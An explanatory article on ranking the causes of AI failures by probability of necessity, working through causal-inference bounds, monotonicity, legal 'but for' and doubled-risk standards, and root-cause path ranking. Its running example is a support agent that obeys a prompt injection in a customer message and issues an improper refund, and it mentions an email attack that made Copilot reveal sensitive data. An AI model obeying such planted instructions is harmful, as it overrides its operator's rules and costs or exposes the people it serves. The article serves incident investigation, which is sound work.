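# Ranking the causes of an AI system failure by probability of necessity

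## What does it mean to ask what caused an AI system's failure?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails, the people who run it have to work out what to fix. The fault may lie in the model's training data, the model itself, the instructions it ran under, a tool it called, or elsewhere. They can rank these possible causes by *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that this failure would not have happened without a given cause. Computer scientists developed the ranking for faults in ordinary computer systems, where a program usually does the same thing each time it is given the same inputs. AI systems often do not, because their outputs are partly random. Investigators often cannot examine an AI system's inner workings either, and nobody seems yet to have published an investigation that applies the whole method to an AI incident.

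### A refund that should not have gone out

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses mock tools to demonstrate a simple failure. A company runs a customer-support agent, a language model that can use software tools as well as write. The agent receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and refund the order in full. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes the customer a confirmation. Planted instructions like this, called *prompt injections*, also work on real products. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites security testers who used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal sensitive user data.

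The run's *trajectory* is its ordered record, from the first message to the confirmation. Reading it does not settle what went wrong. The call to the refund tool paid out the money, but as Shah points out, that call only carried out a decision made one step earlier. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the steps of a failed run into the one that introduces an error, those that pass it on, and the one that makes it visible. Under this scheme, the decision to refund introduces the error, the tool call passes it on, and the confirmation is where a supervisor might first notice it.

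Correctly identifying the steps that caused a failure does not explain why the agent decided as it did. An engineer can rewrite a prompt, go back to an older model or add a check to the refund tool, but she cannot change a past decision. The *candidate causes* that matter for repair are therefore the system's parts and settings.

| Part | What it is | How it might have led to the refund |
|---|---|---|
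| Training data | The text and human feedback from which the model learned | Too few examples of ignoring orders hidden in a customer's message |
| Weights | The numbers that training leaves behind, which fix how likely each next word is | A new version that follows planted instructions more readily than the old one |
| System prompt | The company's standing instructions, which precede every conversation | No warning that customers' messages may contain false orders |
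| User and retrieved text | The customer's message and whatever the agent looks up | The planted instruction itself |
| Tools | Programs the agent can call, here order lookup and refunds | A refund tool that pays any amount without approval |
| Serving software | The code that assembles the prompt, runs the model and passes its output to the tools | A filter that misses the planted instruction |

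Several rows of the table can be true of the same failure. Ezell and colleagues separate system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next, from contextual factors such as the task, the tools and the information the agent meets. For a prompt injection, they name weak input screening as a system factor and the web page that carried the malicious text as a contextual one. Different people can act on each of these. The scheme gives investigators hypotheses to test, but to rank them, investigators first need a *contrast* for each candidate, meaning the specific alternative that would have been in its place. "Did the system prompt cause the refund?" has no clear answer until someone adds "compared with last week's version" or "compared with no prompt at all".

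A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and chance affects each choice. From the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the serving software draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, treat the scores as fixed by the weights and the text, so the draw is the only source of randomness. The agent's decision to refund resulted from a series of such draws, so another run with the same message, weights and prompt might have ended in a polite refusal.

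### Incidents, root causes and the "but for" test

Whether the refund counts as an *incident* depends on the definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition covers events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with several others. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses. The EU AI Act requires reporting of a "serious incident", which for property means serious harm, and California's SB 53 mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. One bad refund would probably be included in the database but would fall far short of the EU and Californian thresholds,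 although the causal question is the same whatever the size of the harm.

Engineers call the search for why a system failed *root cause analysis*. Chandler (2004), in the NASA course *Using Root-Cause Analysis to Understand Failures*, complains that analysts tend to stop once they have traced a failure to the part that broke, which tells them what happened but not why. NASA's *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (2019) includes an example that traces a failure further back. A circuit board shut itself off during a test because the current had exceeded a limit of 5 amperes. The current rose because a capacitor had cracked and lost its insulation. The capacitor cracked because its ceramic was weak and someone had touched it up by hand with a soldering iron. The root causes were a manufacturing problem at the supplier and a badly defined procedure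 for touching up parts.

NASA's test for a root cause is that the failure would not have occurred if the cause had been absent. Courts in the English-speaking world use much the same test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant legal criterion for a cause in fact is the "but for" test, under which a defendant's act is a cause if the victim would not have come to the same harm without it. The test is appealing because both blame and repair seem to depend on whether a thing made a difference.

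NASA adds that removing the root cause will prevent the failure from recurring. That is reasonable to expect for a cracked capacitor, but less reasonable for a system that draws its outputs at random, because the agent might occasionally grant an improper refund to a customer who planted no instruction. Removing the planted instruction would then make the refund unlikely but not impossible, so the answer to the "but for" question is a probability instead of a yes or no.

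Regulators have begun to ask what caused an AI system's failure. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, an incident report includes a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the factors behind them, including inputs. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not yet explained how to conduct this analysis. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still called incident analysis in AI safety "nascent".

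### What goes with failure, what changes it, and what would have happened

Suppose the company searches its logs and finds that improper refunds cluster at night. This association may exist only because the people who plant instructions prefer to write at night. If so, closing the night service would lead them to send the same messages during the day.

A better method is to run an experiment. The company could send the agent a thousand messages with the planted instruction and a thousand without it, then compare how often the agent pays out. Suppose the rates are 30% with the instruction and 2% without it. The company then knows that the instruction raises the failure rate, and it could reasonably stop there if it only wants fewer bad refunds.

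The cause of the refund that went out is still unknown, because this may have been one of the rare conversations in which the agent would have paid anyway. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes the same problem in medicine, where the question is what fraction of the patients who took a treatment and recovered would have stayed ill without it. No trial can measure that fraction directly, because nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment. Ravfogel and colleagues make a corresponding complaint about research on language models, where people speak of "counterfactuals" after altering a model and sampling fresh text from it. Fresh text shows how the altered model behaves in general, but it doesn't show what that model would have written on the original occasion.

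### A causal model of the refund

Reasoning about a single occasion requires a *structural causal model*, which consists of a set of variables, a function that produces each variable from others, and unobserved *noise* that stands for everything left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas on high, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If something outside the model then forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because changing the flame affects what depends on it, not what it depends on.

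The refund needs three variables. X is 1 if the message contains the planted instruction and 0 if not. D is 1 if the agent decides to refund. Y is 1 if the improper refund goes out. Each has its own noise term, and the rates are the illustrative ones from above:

- X = U<sub>X</sub>, where U<sub>X</sub> stands for whatever led the customer to write as he did.
- D = 1 if U<sub>D</sub> is below 0.30 when X = 1, or below 0.02 when X = 0; otherwise D = 0. U<sub>D</sub> is a random number between 0 and 1 and stands for the draws of the language model.
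- Y = D × U<sub>Y</sub>, where U<sub>Y</sub> is 1 if the refund tool is working and 0 if it is down.

An *intervention*, written do(X = 0), replaces the line for X with the constant 0 and leaves the other lines alone. This differs from selecting past conversations where X happened to be 0, since those may have come from other customers at other hours. Intervening assumes that the mechanisms are autonomous, so that one can change without disturbing the rest. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) traces this assumption to Pearl.

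Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. For the refund they go as follows.

1. Infer the noise from what happened. The refund went out, so the tool was working and U<sub>Y</sub> = 1. The agent decided to refund with the planted instruction in front of it, so U<sub>D</sub> was somewhere below 0.30, with every value in that range equally likely.
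2. Change one variable. Set X = 0, as if the customer had sent the same message without the planted instruction.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred noise. The agent now refunds only if U<sub>D</sub> is below 0.02. The chance of that, given that U<sub>D</sub> is below 0.30, is 0.02 / 0.30, or about 7 per cent.

So in this model, there is a 93 per cent probability that the refund would not have gone out without the planted instruction. Running the agent on a fresh batch of clean messages would have suggested 98 per cent. The figures differ because the first step treats the actual refund as evidence that the draw on this occasion leaned towards refunding, and a fresh run discards that evidence.

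Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, measured how much this matters in a working system. Their agent, built on the language model Llama 3 8B, took requests from a network operator, configured a 5G base station and reported on the result. They asked what would have happened if a request had been worded differently. Over 100 test cases, the three-step method predicted the station's data throughput with an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for an independent run of the whole system under the new request. For delays, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. They could check their answers only because the "real" network was an emulator, which they could rerun with the same random seed. A company can't rerun its agent's interaction with an actual customer in this way.

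### What the three steps demand

The refund calculation was easy because the model already specified its noise. An investigator of a real agent has to recover that noise. Farzaneh and colleagues had a record of the language model's share of the noise, since their software generated the random numbers and kept them. They had to estimate the network's share from its behaviour, using a neural network they had trained for the purpose. If the operator of a support agent kept no random numbers, the language model's share is missing as well.

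The language model's probabilities can't replace the hidden noise that a counterfactual calculation needs. Galhotra and Halpern show why with an example that amounts to a coin toss. A coin has come up heads, and we ask how probable heads would have been if nothing had been changed. The answer is obviously 1. But if the causal model describes the coin only by a table of chances, the three steps return one half, because the table contains no hidden noise for the first step to update. A language model's next-token probabilities are this kind of table.

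The probabilities also don't determine how the noise enters. Suppose that, without the planted instruction, the agent refunds when U<sub>D</sub> is above 0.98 instead of below 0.02. Both failure rates stay the same, so we could not distinguish this version from the original using logs or experiments. But every run with U<sub>D</sub> below 0.30 would now have ended without a refund if the instruction had been absent, so the probability of necessity rises from 93 to 100 per cent. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) states the general result that data alone cannot distinguish between mechanisms that give the same probabilities under intervention. Somebody therefore has to specify how a language model's sampling works before the question of what it would have written has a definite answer.

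The third step requires running the same mechanism again with one thing changed. By the time anyone investigates, the company may have replaced the weights or edited the system prompt, and the status of the customer's order may have changed. Even an unchanged system may produce a different output. Shah reports that models hosted by outside providers vary from run to run at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from sampling, because the arithmetic depends slightly on how the provider batches requests. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did reproduce its outputs exactly. If the candidate cause is the training data, the investigator has to rerun the training.

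When hardware fails, NASA instructs projects to stop work at once, record the state of everything and change nothing, not even a cable, until the review board agrees. NASA classifies failures that a project cannot reproduce within its resources as "cannot duplicate". It treats them as unresolved and recommends that the board list the explanations it has not ruled out and state whether a risk remains.

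## What is the probability of necessity, and how is it estimated?

The refund calculation gave 93 per cent under one assumption about the random draw and 100 per cent under another, although both assumptions fitted the same failure rates. An investigator therefore can't get a single figure from failure rates alone, but she can calculate the range in which it must lie. Sometimes that range is narrow enough to be useful.

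### Three probabilities of causation

Pearl (1999) gave the definitions that researchers still use in *Probabilities of causation*. In this notation, x means that the candidate cause X is present, x′ that its contrast is in place, y that the case ends in failure, and y′ that it does not. A subscript marks an intervention, so y<sub>x′</sub> means that the case would have ended in failure if someone had set X to x′, whatever X actually was. The bar | means "given that".

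- **Probability of necessity:** PN = P(y′<sub>x′</sub> | x, y). Given that the cause was present and the failure happened, this is the probability that there would have been no failure without the cause.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** PS = P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′). Given that neither was present, this is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the failure.
- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency:** PNS = P(y<sub>x</sub>, y′<sub>x′</sub>). This is the probability that a case picked at random would fail with the cause and not fail without it.

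In the original refund model, with the refund tool always working, PN is 93 per cent, PS is 29 per cent and PNS is 28 per cent. So the refund very probably would not have gone out without the planted instruction, but adding that instruction to a conversation that had ended harmlessly would have produced a refund less than a third of the time. Pearl's example of a high PN with a low PS is a rifle shot from 1,000 metres. Such shots hardly ever hit, but when one does kill somebody, the victim would have lived without it.

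The three quantities satisfy PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS. A case that would fail with the cause but not without it either has the cause and fails, or lacks the cause and does not fail. The two terms are the probabilities of such a case occurring in each of these ways.

Pearl also proves that PN stays the same if a later step blocks failures at random. Suppose the refund tool is down half the time. Half as many refunds go out, and PS drops to about 14 per cent. PN is still 93 per cent, because the refund went out in the case under investigation, so the tool must have worked. Some methods use a *weak* probability of necessity, which ignores what happened in the actual case. For the refund, it would be 98 per cent if the tool always worked.

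### Why a perfect experiment is not enough

Suppose the company could test a new system prompt against the old one on unlimited conversations, assigning the prompts at random and recording every result correctly. We assume for now that each conversation has a fixed outcome under each prompt, so it belongs to one of four types.

| Type | With the new prompt | With the old prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Doomed | Fails | Fails |
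| Caused | Fails | Does not fail |
| Prevented | Does not fail | Fails |
| Immune | Does not fail | Does not fail |

The failure rate with the new prompt, p, is the share of doomed conversations plus the share of caused ones. The failure rate with the old prompt, q, is the share of doomed conversations plus the share of prevented ones. PN is the caused share divided by p. But p and q aren't enough to determine the shares of all four types, even though the shares must add up to one. More data would make the estimates of p and q more precise, but it wouldn't help separate the doomed conversations from the caused ones, because nobody observes the same conversation under both prompts.

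Pearl illustrates the problem with a bet on a fair coin. You bet on heads and win a dollar without seeing the coin. If the bookmaker pays whenever the bet matches the coin, the coin must have come up heads, so a bet on tails would have lost and PN is 1. If the bookmaker instead ignores your bet and pays whenever the coin comes up heads, you would also have won by betting on tails, so PN is 0. In both games, bets on heads and bets on tails each win half the time, so an experimenter who recorded only bets and winnings could not tell the games apart.

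### Combining an experiment with the logs

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, worked out how far an experiment combined with observational data, such as ordinary logs, can narrow down PN. They wrote the unknowns as eight probabilities, one for each combination of a case's type and whether the cause was present, and then searched for the lowest and highest PN that fitted all the data, a result that also follows from counting.

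1. The experiment gives P(y<sub>x′</sub>), the share of all cases that would fail without the cause.
2. Some of those cases really did lack the cause, and they appear in the logs as P(x′, y). Subtracting them leaves A = P(y<sub>x′</sub>) − P(x′, y), the share of all cases that had the cause but would have failed without it too.
3. These cases divide in some unknown proportion between those that had the cause and failed, P(x, y), and those that had it and did not fail, P(x, y′).
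4. PN is lowest if as many of them as possible are among the failures. It is then 1 − A / P(x, y), or 0 if that is negative.
5. PN is highest if as many as possible are among the non-failures. Only A − P(x, y′) is then left over, so PN is 1 − (A − P(x, y′)) / P(x, y), or 1 if nothing is left over.

Substituting for A gives the published bounds:

max(0, [P(y) − P(y<sub>x′</sub>)] / P(x, y)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, [P(y′<sub>x′</sub>) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y))

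Tian and Pearl call these bounds *sharp*, meaning that nobody can narrow them without assuming something more.

One example is an imaginary lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people assigned to take the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 assigned not to. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who declined it. The trial alone seems to favour the manufacturer, because 14 of the 16 deaths look as if they would have happened anyway. But the trial also implies that 28 of the 2,000 people outside it would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among people who declined it account for all of these, so both people who died after taking the drug outside the trial would have lived without it, and PN is 1.

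The two sets of data differ so much because terminally ill patients avoided the drug. This is an example of *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both whether the cause is present and whether the failure happens. Tian and Pearl admit that they made up the numbers, but confounding could easily mislead an AI company too. Suppose a company sends the harder half of its conversations to a new prompt, which fails 4% of the time, while the old prompt fails 1% of the time on the easier half. The new prompt looks four times as bad. An engineer then tries the old prompt on a random sample of all conversations and finds that it fails 2% of the time. This means the old prompt must fail on 3% of the hard conversations, which lowers the lower bound on PN from 0.75 to 0.25.

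### Failure rates of 4% and 90%

Confounding disappears if the investigator decides at random which conversations get which prompt. P(y<sub>x</sub>) is then simply the failure rate p, and P(y<sub>x′</sub>) is q. If a share c of cases had the cause, the top of the lower bound becomes c(p − q), the top of the upper bound becomes c(1 − q), and the bottom of both becomes cp. The c cancels:

max(0, (p − q) / p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q) / p)

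Tian and Pearl credit this form to James Robins and Sander Greenland, who published it in 1989. Logs add nothing here because, as Shu and Li (2026) point out in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, observational data help only when whatever determined who got the cause was related to how they would respond to it.

Suppose a prompt change raises the failure rate from 1% to 4%. In the same 1,000 conversations, the old prompt would produce 10 failures and the new one 40. Between 0 and 10 of those 40 would also have happened under the old prompt, so between 30 and 40 would not have. PN is therefore between 0.75 and 1.

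Another change might raise the failure rate from 60% to 90%. In 100 conversations, the new prompt produces 90 failures, and the old one would produce 60. The new prompt succeeds in only 10 conversations, so at most 10 of the old prompt's 60 failures can be among those, and at least 50 must be among the 90. Between 50 and 60 of the 90 failures would therefore have happened anyway, and PN is between 0.33 and 0.44.

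The second change adds 30 failures per hundred conversations, while the first adds 3. The second still ranks lower by PN because most of the failures that occur with it would have happened without it. The number of extra failures is probably the right measure for deciding which prompt to withdraw, and PN is the right measure for explaining a particular failure.

When the cause raises the failure rate, the width of the interval is q/p or (1 − p)/p, whichever is smaller. PN is exactly 1 if the system never fails without the cause, and exactly 1 − q if it always fails with the cause. For the refund, with failure rates of 30% with the cause and 2% without it, the bounds are 0.93 and 1, the same as the PN values from the two versions of its causal model.

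### Monotonicity

A single figure requires a further assumption. The usual one is *monotonicity*, which says that the cause never prevents a failure that would otherwise have happened. The "prevented" type is then empty, every failure without the cause would also be a failure with it, and the doomed share is exactly q. What was the lower bound becomes the exact value:

PN = (p − q) / p = 1 − q/p

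For the two prompt changes, that gives 0.75 and 0.33.

Pearl applies the formula to leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah, downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada. There were 30 deaths among 69,160 children with high exposure to fallout and 16 among 59,026 with low exposure. If nothing confounds the comparison and radiation never protects anyone from leukaemia, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that an exposed child who died would otherwise have survived. Robins and Greenland objected to the second assumption (monotonicity) because doctors use radiation to treat cancer, and exposure might conceivably have helped a few children.

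The assumption is much less likely to hold for prompts. Suppose a company tells its support agent to keep every answer under a hundred words. This helps customers with simple questions, because the agent has less room to make promises it shouldn't, but it hurts customers with complicated returns, because the agent leaves out steps. The figures below are invented.

| Conversations | Failures, old prompt | Failures, new prompt |
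|---|---|---|
| 600 simple | 90 | 10 |
| 400 complicated | 10 | 110 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 120 |

At most 10 of the 110 failures in complicated conversations would have happened under the old prompt, so the edit was necessary for at least 100 of the 120 failures, and PN is at least 0.83. An investigator who looks only at the totals and assumes monotonicity gets a PN of 1 − 100/120, or 0.17, and will probably start looking for another cause.

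An edit can cause many failures even if the total number of failures stays the same. *Estimating Individualized Causes of Effects by Leveraging Population Data* (Mueller, 2021) describes an imaginary trial in which 40% of patients recover with a treatment and 40% recover without it. The trial results would look the same whether the treatment did nothing or cured 40% of patients and stopped another 40% from recovering.

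Data can sometimes refute monotonicity. Tian and Pearl show that monotonicity requires the overall failure rate in the logs to lie between the two experimental rates, P(y<sub>x′</sub>) ≤ P(y) ≤ P(y<sub>x</sub>). A violation means either that the cause sometimes prevents failures or that the logs and the experiment cover different populations. Passing the test proves little, because the hundred-word edit would pass it if the company had assigned the prompts at random. Looking for a subgroup in which the edit reduces failures is a better check. Without that check, it is safer to report 1 − q/p as a lower bound.

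### "More likely than not"

Courts face the same problem in ordinary civil cases, where a plaintiff has to show that the defendant's act more likely than not caused the harm. Tian and Pearl translate this standard as a PN above one half. The *relative risk* is p/q, the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. When nothing confounds the comparison, PN is at least 1 − q/p, so a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above one half.

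Some American courts have used this as a rule. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a litigator's collection of cases, quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982), which held that if swine flu vaccination more than doubled the risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, it was more likely than not the cause of a given vaccinated person's illness. In 1994 the first edition of a reference manual for US judges said that relative risk could be adapted to the "50% plus" standard. According to Schachtman Law, defence lawyers quickly took this to mean that plaintiffs needed to show a doubled risk. Other courts disagreed. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a "doubling dose" analysis in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

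The standard objection is that a doubled risk is neither needed nor enough. It isn't needed because 1 − q/p is only a lower bound on PN. In Pearl's figures, fallout raised the risk of leukaemia death by a factor of 1.6. Unless one assumes monotonicity, PN is then between 0.375 and 1, and much of that range is above one half. An exposure may also bring on at fifty a disease that a person would otherwise have developed at seventy. A study that counts who is ill by eighty finds no extra cases, although that person lost twenty healthy years to the exposure. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation*, which follows arguments by Greenland, concludes that a doubled risk is necessary only under restrictive biological assumptions that nobody knows to be true.

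A doubled risk isn't enough if the study was confounded, as in the example of the harder conversations, where a ratio of 4 was compatible with a PN of 0.25. It also isn't enough if the plaintiff differs from the average person in the study. Tian and Pearl report that the statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark made this second point and wanted the probability calculated for people who share the plaintiff's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that, taken to the extreme, this would mean describing the plaintiff in such detail that PN could only be 0 or 1. They think the law calls for using the most specific characteristics for which reliable data exist. Schachtman Law defends the doubled-risk rule similarly, arguing that if there is serious evidence that a subgroup responds differently, researchers can study that subgroup and apply the same arithmetic to it.

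That reply seems right to me for an AI system only up to a point.

Investigators can narrow the group much further than an epidemiologist can, to repeated runs of the conversation that failed. The remaining variation comes from the model's random draws, and it is debatable whether there is then a true value of PN for the interval to contain.

### Narrower bounds and more than two outcomes

Splitting the conversations about the hundred-word limit into simple and complicated ones raised the lower bound from 0.17 to 0.83. Mueller develops this idea by calculating bounds within groups that share a characteristic and then combining them. He also uses *mediators*, variables on the path from cause to outcome, such as the agent's decision to refund.

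Better bounds can change a ranking. In one of Mueller's examples, with invented survival rates, a vaccine trial shows survival rising from 37% to 57% among people aged 60 and over and from 45% to 55% among younger people, so the older group seems to benefit more. The trial shows only that the share of people the vaccine saves (the PNS) is between 20% and 57% for the older group and between 10% and 55% for the younger. Adding data on who chose to be vaccinated narrows these ranges to 20–40% for the older group and 40–55% for the younger, which puts the younger group first.

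Investigators can also make a weaker assumption than monotonicity, called *positive dependence*, which means that cases that would go badly without the cause also tend to go badly with it. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends PN to outcomes measured on a scale, such as the size of a refund, and finds that this assumption can tighten the bounds substantially. For a yes-or-no failure without confounding, it limits PN to at most 1 − q, so the prompt change that raised failures from 60% to 90% would have a PN between 0.33 and 0.40. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) instead uses whatever an investigator knows about the causal structure, even if she can't draw the whole diagram.

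A candidate cause often has several alternatives to compare it with, and failures come in several kinds. An agent might have run under any of three prompts, and it might have issued a refund, refused one or passed the customer to a human. Li and Pearl (2024) derived bounds for such cases in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*. Their example is a cancer patient who wants to know the probability that surgery would kill him, chemotherapy would change nothing and radiation would cure him. In the invented trial data, each of these results occurs in more than 60% of the patients given that treatment, but the probability that all three are true of the same patient is below 10%.

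Li and Pearl's bounds for combinations like this one are valid but wider than they need to be. The older method of searching over every possible type of case gives the narrowest bounds, but it needs 100 billion variables when cause and outcome can each take ten values. In October 2026, Shu and Li proved that a single formula gives the narrowest bounds for any number of values. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) uses group characteristics and mediators to tighten the many-valued bounds further.

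All these formulas treat the failure rates as known, but an investigator has to estimate them. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) addresses how much data that takes. Rare failures require many runs. If 1,000 runs with each prompt produce 40 failures for one and 10 for the other, the estimated lower bound on PN is 0.75, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 0.50 to 0.87. With only 100 runs each, the investigator would expect to see four failures and one, which are too few to rank the causes.

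The runs also have to resemble the case that failed. Xie and Li, in *Probabilities of Causation*, found that without further assumptions, data from one part of a population don't narrow the range of PN for another part, where it can still be anywhere from 0 to 1. If a company has tested its two prompts only on conversations in English, it can't put any bounds on PN for a failure in Portuguese unless it assumes that the agent behaves similarly in both languages.

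## How can whole chains of causes be ranked?

The bounds on PN apply to one cause at a time, but software failures often come at the end of a chain of causes. *Probabilities of Causation and Root Cause Analysis with Quasi-Markovian Models* (Laurentino, Cozman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buggy security upgrade that makes a program leak memory until the service goes down. Restarting the program stops the leak only temporarily, and engineers have to withdraw the upgrade to fix it permanently.

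Ranking the system's parts by PN would probably put the leak first. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Probability of Root Cause* that if the upgrade can bring down the service only through the leak, the leak's PN is at least as high as the upgrade's, given monotonicity, no confounding and independent noise. Laurentino and colleagues therefore rank whole chains, from a root cause to the outage. They designed their method for *microservices*, the small programs that together make up a large website or banking app. One slow program can delay all the others that call it.

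### Turning a causal graph into a range for PN

The method needs logs of both normal operation and failures, and a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. It doesn't need an experiment, because knowing the graph also narrows the range of PN. Laurentino and colleagues assume that the graph is correct and has no loops, that each variable takes a finite number of values, and that the hidden influences are independent of one another. They also assume that each observed variable has at most one hidden parent, which they call "arguably the most restrictive" assumption. The method still allows for some confounding, because one hidden parent can affect several variables. For example, a surge in traffic can slow two services at once.

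The refund shows how the graph leads to a range. The planted instruction affects the agent's decision, and the decision affects whether the money goes out. Conversations again divide into four types, but this time separately for each step. Let *a* be the share of conversations in which the decision follows the instruction (a refund with it, none without it), and *b* the share in which the payment follows the decision. Let *a*′ and *b*′ be the shares in which they do the opposite. The instruction was necessary if both steps followed or both reversed, so

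PN = (*ab* + *a*′*b*′) / P(y | x)

The logs give P(y | x), the failure rate when the instruction is present. They also limit the four shares, which have to add up to the observed rates. A computer then searches for the lowest and highest PN that fit these limits. If the refund tool always works, *b* is 1, *b*′ is 0 and *a* is between 0.28 and 0.30, so PN is between 0.93 and 1, as before.

That search was easy because *b* was known. Usually the computer has to find the highest value of a product of unknowns. It can solve a problem that only adds unknowns (a *linear program*) quickly and exactly, but products are harder, and the difficulty grows with the number of unknowns multiplied together (the *degree*). Each hidden variable adds one to the degree.

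Laurentino and colleagues work through an example with seven observed variables and six hidden ones. They draw the graph twice, once for what happened and once for what would have happened, and connect both copies to the same hidden variables. This gives a problem of degree 6, which they reduce in two steps.

1. Two of the observed variables can't affect the answer, so they delete both, along with their hidden parents. They also merge the two copies of any variable that the intervention leaves unchanged. The degree falls to 4.
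2. One of the remaining variables separates the cause and the outcome from everything further upstream. The logs show how often this variable takes each value, so those frequencies can replace the whole upstream part of the graph. The degree falls to 2.

The first step uses an older technique by Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, and the second uses a new theorem. An optimisation program then found the range for PN in under 10 milliseconds. The input probabilities printed for this example add up to 1.63 instead of 1, so the speed is informative but the range is not.

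Long chains remain difficult even without confounding. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) includes a chain with two intermediate steps and independent noise, for which the bounds on PNS still involve a product of three unknowns. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) assumes only an order in which the variables can affect one another, which makes the problem linear again. The resulting ranges may be wider, because an order rules out fewer possibilities than a full graph.

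### Weak measures

Because PN takes this much work, Laurentino and colleagues also tried weak PN and a matching measure of sufficiency, both inspired by earlier research on manufacturing faults:

- **Weak probability of necessity:** P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)), the probability of no failure when someone removes the cause.
- **Weak probability of sufficiency:** P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the probability of failure when someone introduces the cause.

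An engineer can measure either with a single experiment, and sometimes calculate it exactly from logs and a graph. But weak PN barely separates causes from non-causes when failures are rare. Suppose a service fails 1% of the time and the colour of a button has no effect on failures. With a different colour the service would still work 99% of the time, so the colour has a weak PN of 0.99, even though its PN is 0. A fault that caused every failure would have a weak PN of 1, only 0.01 higher.

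### Walking upstream from the outage

Once every variable has a score, the ranking goes as follows.

1. Start at the outage and move to each of its direct causes, then to the causes of those, and so on.
2. At each move, compare the change in score with the median of the earlier changes on that branch. If the new change is more than α times the median, stop there and treat the last variable before the jump as the root cause. Otherwise continue until there is nothing further upstream.
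3. Give the path a score of *w* times the root cause's value plus the sum of the values of the other variables on the path. The weight *w* is at least 1 and gives the root cause extra importance.
4. Rank the paths by score.

Laurentino and colleagues set both α and *w* to 2. Suppose the causes of an outage, going upstream, are a crash with a PN of 0.80, high memory use with 0.75, a memory leak with 0.72 and a new deployment with 0.30. PN first falls by 0.05 and then by 0.03, so the median change is 0.04. The next fall is 0.42, more than twice the median, so the search stops at the leak, which is the root cause. The path's score is 2 × 0.72 + 0.75 + 0.80, or 2.99.

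The published pseudocode differs slightly from this description. It keeps the variable beyond the jump, which would make the new deployment the root cause, and it counts the root twice in the sum. For the refund, the tool call and the agent's decision both have a PN of 1, and the planted instruction has a PN of 0.93. The first change is zero, so twice the median is also zero, and the drop to 0.93 is enough to end the search. The root cause is then the agent's decision according to the prose, but the planted instruction according to the pseudocode.

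Adding up the values also favours long chains. With *w* = 2, a single cause with a PN of 0.8 scores 1.6, while a chain of three causes with a PN of 0.5 each scores 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. The chain ranks higher although each of its causes is less likely to have been necessary. Logging a chain in more detail can also raise its score. If engineers split the call to the refund tool into a request and a payment, they add a step with a PN of 1, and the score rises by 1 although the failure is the same. This seems to me a serious problem for AI systems, because an agent's trajectory can be divided into steps in many ways.

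*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) addresses a similar problem in combining scores for how unusual each part of a system is. A plain sum would always make a system with many parts look unusual, so the method subtracts a correction. Two independent parts that score 3 each get a combined score of about 4 instead of 6.

Other methods for ranking chains treat length differently. *ProRCA* (2025), a software package for tracing problems in business data, averages the correlations between neighbouring steps, so adding steps does not by itself raise a chain's score. *Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks* (2026) multiplies the probabilities that each event leads to the next. This favours short chains. For example, a chain of five links, each with a probability of 0.8, scores 0.33, which is lower than a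 single link with a probability of 0.5.

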